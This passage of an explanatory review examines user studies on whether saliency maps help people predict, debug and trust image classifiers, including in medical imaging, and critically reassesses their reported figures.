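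Müller warns against drawing strong conclusions from the percentages and groups the studies by what participants had to understand. For AI-focused tasks, this grouping explains much of the disagreement between the studies.

| What participants had to understand | Results with maps |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a fault or bias | The most consistent benefits |
| How the model correctly separates similar classes | Benefits in both studies |
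| Which image features affect the model's performance | Mixed |
| Why the model misclassifies certain images | No benefit in any of three studies |

Maps also helped when participants only had to name the regions that affected a prediction, which is unsurprising because the maps show those regions. In most of the AI-focused studies where the model's accuracy made a difference, maps helped when the model was wrong, and either made no difference or did harm when it was correct.

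### Predicting what a classifier will do

Saliency maps can improve people's predictions of what a model will do, but those predictions may still not be good. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples in which the network had found the animal, missed it or wrongly reported one. Half of the participants saw saliency maps next to the examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about. Participants earned a bonus of 50 pence for each correct answer.

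Participants with maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time and those without 55.1 per cent. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounted to less than one photograph out of 14. The network classified ten of them as containing an animal, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent, better than either group, though participants could not have known this.

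Participants were particularly bad at predicting the network's errors. Across all groups, they correctly anticipated 79.4 per cent of its correct detections, 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. They expected the network to be right on 67 per cent of the photographs, but it was right on only 43 per cent.

Alqaraawi and colleagues report that participants with maps scored 49.2 per cent on false alarms and 43.8 per cent on misses. These figures and the overall averages imply that participants without maps scored about 45 and 30 per cent. Both groups scored about 79 or 80 per cent on correct detections. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from photographs that the network got wrong, as Müller found in other studies, although people with maps still scored slightly below chance on them. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that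 their design can't support firm conclusions about separate types of outcome, because they did not fully vary the order of the photographs and included none in which the network correctly reported no animal.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people said about the network. Participants listed the features they thought mattered to it. Among those with maps, 83.9 per cent of the features named were ones a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6 per cent among those without. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colour. If lighting or contrast affects the prediction, a map that directs attention to the horse's legs could leave its viewer worse informed. The maps may also have been a poor choice for this purpose, because they came from layer-wise relevance propagation with α = 2 and β = 1, applied to VGG16, a combination in which the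 upper layers have little influence on the map.

Colin and colleagues compared six saliency methods in three tasks, with about 240 participants per task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Each person saw maps from only one method, or none. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

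| During training, participants saw | Wolf or husky | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Picture of what stands out, made without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
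| Map made by hiding patches | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

In the wolf task, the network relied on the background. Half of the predictions shown were wrong, so recognizing the animals did not help. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the map made by hiding patches produced significant improvements. In the leaf task, where most people cannot tell the two families apart, gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced significant improvements. The picture made without the network gave no clear benefit in any task, so the successful maps must have contained information about the network that the photograph did not.

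No method helped with the foxes. The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to predict when it would. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed because they show where the network responds but not what it responds to. A person who learns that the background matters can see whether it contains snow, but learning that the ears matter doesn't tell them whether the network is responding to the ears' width, colour or shape. In support of this, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar.

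This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because the study had only three tasks and they differed in many other ways, including the network and the kind of rule it had learned. The data count against another explanation, that the fox maps described the network less accurately. Occlusion test scores were no worse for the foxes than for the other tasks, and in the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods with the best occlusion scores were among the least useful to people.

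### Expecting the model to see what people see

Participants in these studies tend to expect too much of a network. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) attribute this to "belief projection", people's assumption that the network will classify an image as they would.

In one experiment, 631 people saw photographs from ImageNet with two possible labels and were asked which one a network had chosen. The experiment included twice as many of the network's mistakes as its correct predictions. Someone who knew every right label and expected the network to choose it would have anticipated all of its correct predictions and none of its mistakes.

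The 76 participants who saw only the photographs and labels came fairly close to this pattern, anticipating 85.3 per cent of the network's correct predictions but only 32.5 per cent of its mistakes. Projection was strongest for familiar objects, with participants wrongly expecting the network to be right more often when a category was easier for people.

Another group saw saliency maps and four example photographs chosen to be helpful. They anticipated more of the model's mistakes (44.0 per cent) but fewer of its correct predictions (78.9 per cent). Their overall accuracy was 55.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for the group without explanations.

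The overall improvement depends on the network being wrong unusually often. If it were wrong about 10 per cent of images, the same rates would give an accuracy of 80.0 per cent without explanations and 75.4 per cent with them. The explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the network were wrong more than about 36 per cent of the time, and few people would use such a network. With a more accurate network, someone who mainly wants to catch mistakes might still accept the loss in overall accuracy.

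These figures are for maps and examples together. To isolate the effect of the maps, Yang and colleagues compared all the conditions with maps to all those without, and found that maps improved people's predictions when the network was wrong and worsened them when it was right. Their regression coefficients imply that maps multiplied the odds of a participant expecting a mistake by about 1.5 when there was one and by about 1.75 when there wasn't. The maps seem to have made people more suspicious in general, with little sign that they helped people decide which predictions to suspect. This is a weak result given that participants could see the map of the photograph they were judging.

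The maps weakened belief projection, since the extra suspicion was greatest for familiar objects. Someone new to a network benefits from learning that it can fail on an image that looks easy. But this lesson is general, so it doesn't require a new map for every prediction, and a few examples of the network's mistakes might teach it as well.

### Confirming a suspected shortcut

Müller found the most consistent benefits in fault-finding tasks. Maps would also be most valuable there, because a model that relies on a shortcut can make correct predictions for the wrong reason, and the viewer can't tell this from the label.

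In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. One model was sound, and another had learned to rely on the background. In the other cases, the training data had wrong labels, the top layer had been reset to random weights, or the photographs showed breeds the model had never learned.

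Testers rejected the models with the last three faults mainly because the predicted labels were wrong, so they hardly needed the maps. Their ratings of the model that relied on the background are therefore the most informative. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, that model's median rating was 2, against 4 for the sound model. With integrated gradients, both models had a median of 3. With every method, most testers said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected.

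Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that the ratings were spread out and that some testers would still have sold the model. Still, a two-point drop is good evidence that the maps conveyed something, at least with two of the methods. The main results compare saliency methods with one another and don't include a group that saw only predictions, so it is uncertain how much the maps themselves contributed.

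Asking people directly about a possible shortcut doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the method TCAV, describes an experiment with photographs that had captions written on them. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on such images, with different proportions of misleading captions. By their approximate measure, every network relied much more on the picture than on the caption. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network.

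People using the maps chose the right answer 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. People who saw one network's maps for photographs of taxis thought the caption was more important. The 52 per cent result is consistent with the watermark experiment on cats and dogs. It is stronger evidence against these maps than an uncertain rating would be, because participants had only two options and knew exactly what to look for.

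Müller describes a related asymmetry in a 2023 study by Achtibat and colleagues. Maps helped people recognise that a model relied on an artefact in the images, but were less helpful for recognising that it didn't. People's performance also depended on the method, improving with Grad-CAM but staying at chance with integrated gradients.

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a particular shortcut can test for it directly by adding and removing the cue, so a map that confirms the suspicion adds little information.

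### Discovering an unsuspected one

It is harder to find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a tag that a hospital prints on its images.

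To study such cases, they planted three cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue appeared with a single class during training. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue made it switch to that class for more than 85 per cent of the images it had assigned to other classes. A sound network had to switch for less than 10 per cent, whatever the cue and class.

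The first test involved no human viewers. It used SSIM to compare each map of a tagged image with an ideal picture in which only the tag is bright. On the hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.67 for gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, so they highlighted the tag. But the sound network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.56, although that network did not rely on the tag. On the dog photographs, the sound network's gradient maps scored slightly higher than the faulty network's, at 0.76 and 0.71. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily mistake a sound network for a faulty one. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

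The engineer may also be looking at images without the tag, and a map cannot highlight something that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound networks for untagged hand X-rays. Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but maps from two sound networks trained separately could differ as much, and the engineer has only one network to look at. To discover the tag, the engineer has to come across an image that contains it, notice it in the map and realise that it shouldn't matter.

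The researchers then ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend using models that recognise dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants had been told about possible shortcuts. The study included SmoothGrad, TCAV (which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a prediction) and a method that finds the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

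| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without an explanation, people who had not been told about shortcuts gave both models a median rating of 4, so the predictions alone did not reveal the fault. With SmoothGrad maps, the faulty model's median fell to 3, a difference Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant. The sound model's median stayed at 4, so general suspicion does not obviously explain the fall. They still conclude that the maps were ineffective, because 3 is the middle of the scale and not a rejection.

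Both descriptions of the result are fair. A fall of one point could prompt a careful engineer to investigate, which the predictions did not do. But the medians don't show whether participants had found the shortcut or only felt uneasy about an odd-looking map. An engineer needs to identify the shortcut to know what to remove from the training data.

Even among people who had been told about the shortcut, the median rating of the faulty model with SmoothGrad was still 3, and the researchers do not mark the difference from the group without explanations as significant. Only people who had been told about the shortcut and used TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV requires its user to name the concept in advance, so it would not help with a shortcut that nobody suspects. The ratings are also rather erratic. Among people told about shortcuts but given no explanation, the faulty model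 got a higher median than the sound one, and nothing in the design explains why.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on this ability. A high score would show that an explanation contains information about the shortcut, but not that people can extract it, and the caption experiment is a reason to doubt that they can.

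The wolf task by Colin and colleagues is better evidence that people can discover a shortcut from maps. Participants had to work out for themselves what the network was responding to, then predict its output for new images. They saw no maps while predicting, so a map can't have given the answers away. Those who had earlier studied Grad-CAM maps predicted correctly for 82.5 per cent of the images, about 21 percentage points more than those who had studied no maps.

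The conditions were unusually favourable, though. There were only two classes, the network depended heavily on the background, and half of the predictions shown were wrong, which is a strong hint that something other than the animal matters. Snow also fills a large part of a photograph. A hospital tag that appears on a few X-rays among thousands would be much harder to find, especially if the network is nearly always right. The two experiments also gave participants different tasks. Finding the rule helps them predict an output, but to recommend a model they have to decide how serious the problem is.

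### How developers use maps

Most of these participants had a few minutes with an unfamiliar model. At least 62 per cent of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople, and only 6 per cent used AI experts. Developers, by contrast, can spend days with a model, look at hundreds of maps and test any idea they have.

Müller summarises two publications that examined the work of professional developers, by Balayn and colleagues (2022) and Sun and colleagues (2023). In interviews, the developers said that maps helped them form and test hypotheses about the features a model uses, spot unreasonable attention and find out why a model fails under new conditions. Maps also made them aware that a model can be faulty even when its predictions are correct. In a realistic fault-finding exercise, people with more AI expertise relied more on maps.

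This evidence deserves weight because it comes from people who do the work that saliency maps are meant to support, and who have an incentive to drop a tool that wastes their time. These developers also use the maps in a way that the experiments mostly leave out: they get an idea from the map and then check it. A false alarm leads such a developer to run an extra test, but it leads a participant who can only give a rating directly to a wrong answer.

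Interviews can't show how many faults the same developers would have found without maps, or how many they missed with them. By their own accounts, developers tended to stop looking for other problems once they had found an apparent one in a few images, and it often remained unclear whether that problem affected the rest of the data. They also tended to assume that features highlighted in correct predictions were relevant and that those highlighted in incorrect ones were not, which would lead them to overlook a shortcut that produces correct predictions.

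Several of the tools in these studies combined maps with summaries of the model's behaviour across many images. Developers used the summaries to understand the correct predictions, which were the majority, and the maps to look into the mistakes. This division makes sense because a summary can show that a cue recurs across images, which a person looking at one map at a time may not notice.

An experiment could measure how much maps help developers find the shortcuts a model has learned. Researchers would plant several shortcuts in some models and none in others, so that developers can't assume there is always one to find. Two groups of developers would get the same models, data and testing tools, but only one group would get maps. The researchers would count the shortcuts each group found and confirmed within a fixed time, and the harmless features each group wrongly blamed.

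## Testing whether maps help people classify images

In an image-focused task, a person judges the image and the model only advises. For example, a doctor might grade a photograph of a patient's retina after seeing a network's proposed grade. A saliency map could help by showing when to distrust that grade, or by highlighting damage the doctor had missed.

### What to compare

To find out what the map contributes, researchers need to measure the accuracy of four groups or systems: people alone, the model alone, people with the model's answer, and people with both the answer and the map. Suppose people classify 70 of 100 images correctly on their own, 84 with the model's answer, and 85 with the answer and the map. The map then adds only one correct classification beyond what people achieve with the answer. If the model alone classifies 88 correctly, involving people lowers accuracy, with or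 without the map.

Chu, Roy and Andreas made all four comparisons in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020). They asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of faces in photographs. Most participants had help from a network with near-human accuracy. Some saw the network's guess with its own unsigned integrated gradients map. Others saw the same guess with a misleading map, which came either from a second network that had learned to rely on the brightness of the background or from a random procedure that highlighted patches near the edge of the photograph.

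| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and the network's own map | 8.0 |
| Guess and the second network's map | 8.5 |
| Guess and a random map | 8.7 |
| Guess from "Pat", a cartoon robot that "isn't perfect" | 8.0 |
| Guess shown as a range of ages | 8.0 |
| For comparison: the network alone | 8.5 |

The network's guess clearly helped participants, but adding a map made no significant difference. With about 830 guesses per group, the experiment had a 93 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of 0.4 years. But participants had the same average error with Pat, which gave them no information about the face, as with the real map.

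The misleading maps did not significantly reduce people's trust either. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close each person's guess was to the network's. Participants also rated how understandable and reasonable the maps were on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the real maps 5.37 and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the network seemed bad at finding the face, but accepted its guesses because the ages sounded about right. The result may not hold for other saliency methods, because the outlines in unsigned integrated gradients maps come largely from the photograph.

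### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested several kinds of map on a simpler decision. They showed 320 people photographs with a label from ResNet-34 and asked whether the label was correct. Half of the participants worked with ImageNet photographs and half with photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's confidence in its label. One group saw nothing else, and the other groups each saw one of these additions:

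- a Grad-CAM map;
- an extremal perturbation map, which marks the small part of the image that best preserves the network's score for the label;
- a salient-object map, which a separate network makes by finding the most conspicuous object, without using ResNet-34;
- the three training photographs with that label that ResNet-34 represents most similarly to the image.

For each dataset, the researchers chose 150 natural photographs that the network had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled wrongly and 150 adversarial ones, which they had altered almost invisibly to make the network fail. They did not tell participants about the alterations. The table shows how often participants made the right decision, with the adversarial figures calculated from the paper's averages. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

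| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, adversarial | Dogs, natural | Dogs, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 73.2% | 71% | 58.3% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 73.9% | 70% | 58.5% | 65% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.4% | 75% | 55.7% | 59% |
| Salient-object map | 72.3% | 72% | 58.9% | 67% |
| Three training photographs | 76.6% | 75% | 56.7% | 58% |

On ImageNet, the training photographs helped most. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for instance, the photographs showed that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern, which the bird in the picture lacked. A heatmap only highlighted the bird. On the dog images, the training photographs often showed a breed that a layperson couldn't distinguish from the right one. Across all of the dog images, people who saw these photographs or extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than people who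 saw only the confidence score.

The network is right far more often in everyday use than in this experiment, so Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for natural images to match the full datasets. They compared the reweighted results with those of the network alone, where its label was accepted whenever its confidence passed the best threshold. On ImageNet, the network alone was right 80.8 per cent of the time, people shown the confidence score 84.8 per cent, and people shown a heatmap up to 88.8 per cent.

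This looks like a benefit of four percentage points, although the maps had made almost no difference in the experiment itself. Both results are possible because Grad-CAM mainly made people more willing to accept labels. With it, they accepted 89.1 per cent of correct labels, compared with 85.6 per cent without a map, and rejected slightly fewer wrong ones. Accepting more labels helps when most are right, even if the map gives no clue about which are wrong. People using the salient-object map, which contains no information about ResNet-34's decision, also scored about six points above the network alone. The estimates are rough because some depend heavily on groups of 50 images with about 100 answers per method.

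On the dogs, the network alone reached 81.1 per cent accuracy. Only people given the training photographs did better, at 82.9 per cent, while those given just the confidence score or any of the heatmaps did worse. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that maps hurt the human-AI team's performance compared with the AI alone. But people given only the confidence score also did worse than the network, so letting novices overrule a network that was better at identifying the breeds caused much of the loss.

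The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for the six who used training photographs. Knowing how the maps work evidently didn't make the maps much more useful, though the groups were tiny and no expert took the test without an explanation.

### Picking the right map out of four

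A map might be more informative next to the maps for other classes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this as part of 19 studies with 50 participants each. The studies used photographs of 200 bird species and photographs from ImageNet. The researchers usually hid the class names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 per cent. Maps of right and wrong predictions therefore looked similarly convincing. Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. However, they can't show that the maps made people more trusting, because they had no group without maps.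 Without class names, such a group would have had nothing to judge by.

In the other task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and tried to pick the one for the correct class. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction was correct | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Network's prediction was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |

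When the network was wrong about a bird, participants did no better than chance at finding the correct class, but they identified the class the network had chosen 53.6 per cent of the time. The maps thus helped participants identify the network's answer, which a viewer outside an experiment already has, but did not show them that it was wrong.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the fine-grained ratings of vague concepts that HIVE asks people for are unreliable. The four-way choice doesn't have this weakness, because it has a right answer.

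Participants still valued explanations, even though these had barely helped them find mistakes, and they would give up more accuracy for them in high-risk uses. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

### Agreeing with wrong predictions

The dog experiment shows that an explanation can make people less critical. Participants accepted 58 per cent of the wrong labels on natural photographs without an explanation, 68 per cent with extremal perturbation maps, and 67 per cent with the three training photographs. Both explanations also led them to accept more of the correct labels, but only by about four points.

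A likely reason is that the maps usually highlighted part of the dog, whichever breed the network had predicted. Someone who can't tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter sees that the network relied on the dog and takes this as a sign that its prediction is right. Müller also found, across several studies, that people tended to infer that a prediction was right when the map highlighted an informative region. In a 2023 experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, maps that were easy to interpret led people to agree with predictions whether or not they were correct, so a sensible-looking map can do more harm than an obviously bad one.

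Over-reliance also occurs without maps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports that high confidence scores raised 28 health professionals' trust in advice about breast cancer but also made them rely on it too much, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy.

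Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. Half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across all the forms of explanation tested. This is a reason not to count on explanations to reveal errors, but the physicians might have been just as trusting without them.

One proposed remedy is to make people think before they accept advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to review the case deliberately. Chu and colleagues tried a mild version by having one group guess each age before seeing the network's guess. That group's final error was 8.5 years, no better than the 8.4 years for people who saw the network's guess immediately.

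Müller's review found that maps helped in image-focused tasks only when the model was right, and in AI-focused tasks mostly when it was wrong. Müller attributes this to the map's purpose, which is to point to useful evidence in image-focused tasks and to reveal the model's faults in AI-focused ones. The viewer's knowledge may also matter. Someone predicting a network's output for a familiar object already knows the right label, so an oddly placed map makes them suspicious. Someone who doesn't know a dog's breed can't tell whether the label is right, and a map that highlights the dog reassures them. They then agree with the model more often, which automatically improves their accuracy when the model is right and lowers it when the model is wrong.

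### Automatic scores and human performance

Researchers often rank saliency methods by how well their maps match a hand-drawn box around the object. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with people's accuracy on individual images. One was the pointing game, and the other two measured how much the highlighted region overlapped the box. The correlations with accuracy were only 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog images and for extremal perturbation on either dataset.

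The correlations would probably have been low even if well-placed maps did help. Only about two people judged each image with a given map, so the measured accuracy for each pairing was usually 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and such coarse figures make weak relationships hard to detect. The researchers also used only correctly labelled images, most of which people accepted anyway.

Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well Grad-CAM maps located the object and how confident people were in the prediction. This is unsurprising, since people can already see where the object is. Müller reports that scores for how accurately a map reflects the model don't predict how useful the map is either.

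### Doctors with and without maps

Medical images might suit maps better, because the evidence can be small and easy to overlook. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The doctors worked unassisted, with a neural network's scores for each of five grades, or with the scores and a heatmap. The table shows how well they detected moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of these cases they caught, and specificity is the share of the other cases they correctly cleared.

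| | Unassisted | With grades | With grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

The grades account for nearly all of the improvement. If 200 of 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, adding the heatmap would lead doctors to catch two or three more of them and raise about five more false alarms. These differences are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap widely. With both the grades and the heatmap, the doctors graded patients with retinopathy more accurately but patients without it less accurately. The loss of accuracy matters in screening, where most patients are healthy. Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* reports that 70 per cent of the images showed no retinopathy.

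*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) presents the study as evidence that explanations help doctors, but both of its worked examples compare unassisted doctors with doctors who saw only the grades.

Whether assisted doctors outperformed the model alone depended on their specialty. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy* reports accuracies of 46.3 per cent for unassisted general ophthalmologists, 57.9 per cent for the network and 62.3 per cent for unassisted retina specialists. With assistance, the specialists exceeded the network but the generalists only matched it, so the generalists would have served their patients about as well by accepting its grades. Assistance also slowed the doctors down. This effect shrank with practice, most sharply for the heatmap, so a longer study might have found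 more favourable results for the maps.

Müller found that maps usually gave medical experts no advantage over the same support without maps, and the same was true of experts looking for mines in sonar images. The main counterexample is a study of chest X-rays by Senoner and colleagues (2024). *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with the model's predictions and maps than with the predictions alone. They were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. A general increase in agreement with the model can't explain both changes, so the maps apparently helped these experts judge individual predictions.

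Some recent clinical results look stronger than their study designs can support. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without and then with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But some of the improvement could come from practice, since they had already read every image once. The radiologists could also get hints of the model's finding from the maps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the model's advice.

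The mix of cases also affects how useful the maps appear. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* tested a network that produces its own evidence maps for early retinopathy. Two thirds of the images in its clinical study showed the disease, and the network was wrong on a quarter of them. Sayres and colleagues found that heatmaps helped most with diseased eyes, so a set with many diseased eyes makes the maps look more useful than they would in ordinary screening. But the network's high error rate makes the task harder than usual.

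Radiologists can also find maps too vague. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed maps for a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights and of highlights in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model. Their distrust may protect them from over-reliance, but it also means the maps did not help them with the diagnosis.

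### When location is what the viewer lacks

Colin and colleagues' explanation for the fox task, that maps show where but not what, may apply to image-focused tasks too. In Müller's account, a map should help only if people can't find the relevant place themselves and will understand what they see there. This account fits many of the failures. People already know where the object is in an ordinary photograph, and they can see an unfamiliar dog's ears without knowing which breed has ears like that.

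A chess study by Puri and colleagues (2019) is also consistent with this. Experienced players looked for the best move in a position, using saliency maps that highlighted pieces and squares. They already knew how every piece moves, so much of the difficulty was in finding the few pieces that mattered. One kind of map helped them considerably, but two others made them perform worse, because those maps highlighted too much or too little of the board and players tended to overlook what a map left out.

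If maps help by showing people where to look, highlighting the wrong place should hurt performance. Müller and colleagues (2024) found this in a simulated quality-control task, where people spotting defects performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no highlights. Random maps did not make people worse at guessing age, presumably because they already knew where the face was and paid little attention to the map.

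Among the uses of maps that focus on the image, teaching has the most consistent benefits. Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) taught novices to tell similar categories apart, such as species of butterfly. After each answer, learners saw a map of the regions that distinguish the correct category. People trained this way classified more images correctly in a later test. Wang and Vasconcelos also found that real maps worked better than randomly chosen regions, so the benefit didn't come merely from highlighting part of the image.

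Unlike a single map next to an uncertain prediction, teaching also gives learners the right answer together with the location, and lets them compare the same wing spot across many examples until its meaning becomes clear. Both teaching methods also chose which images to show, and the complete method usually worked better than maps alone.

Studies of experts give the explanation some further support. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2024 chest X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues, in which doctors were more accurate when explanations pointed to features of the image than when they showed similar cases. Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse for laypeople on ImageNet. A radiologist knows what a lesion looks like but may need to be shown where it is, while a layperson can find the bird in a photo but needs examples to recognize it as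 a lorikeet.

The explanation is tentative, because Müller worked out the categories of task after seeing the results, and some evidence doesn't fit well. Müller suggests that maps failed in the age experiment because people knew where to look but couldn't convert wrinkles into years. But Chu and colleagues gave another group, instead of the network's guess, a short written guide with advice to look mainly around the eyes and at lines on the face, then around the mouth and nose. This reduced their error by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for the network's guess. So advice about where to look did help when someone had condensed 200 maps into a few words, although individual maps without the guess had no significant effect.

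In the retina study, adding a heatmap to the model's grades helped doctors hardly more than the grades alone, even though the task seems well suited to maps because the signs of disease are small and ophthalmologists know what they look like. One possible reason is that doctors already look again when they see a high grade, and their training then lets them find the damage without a map.
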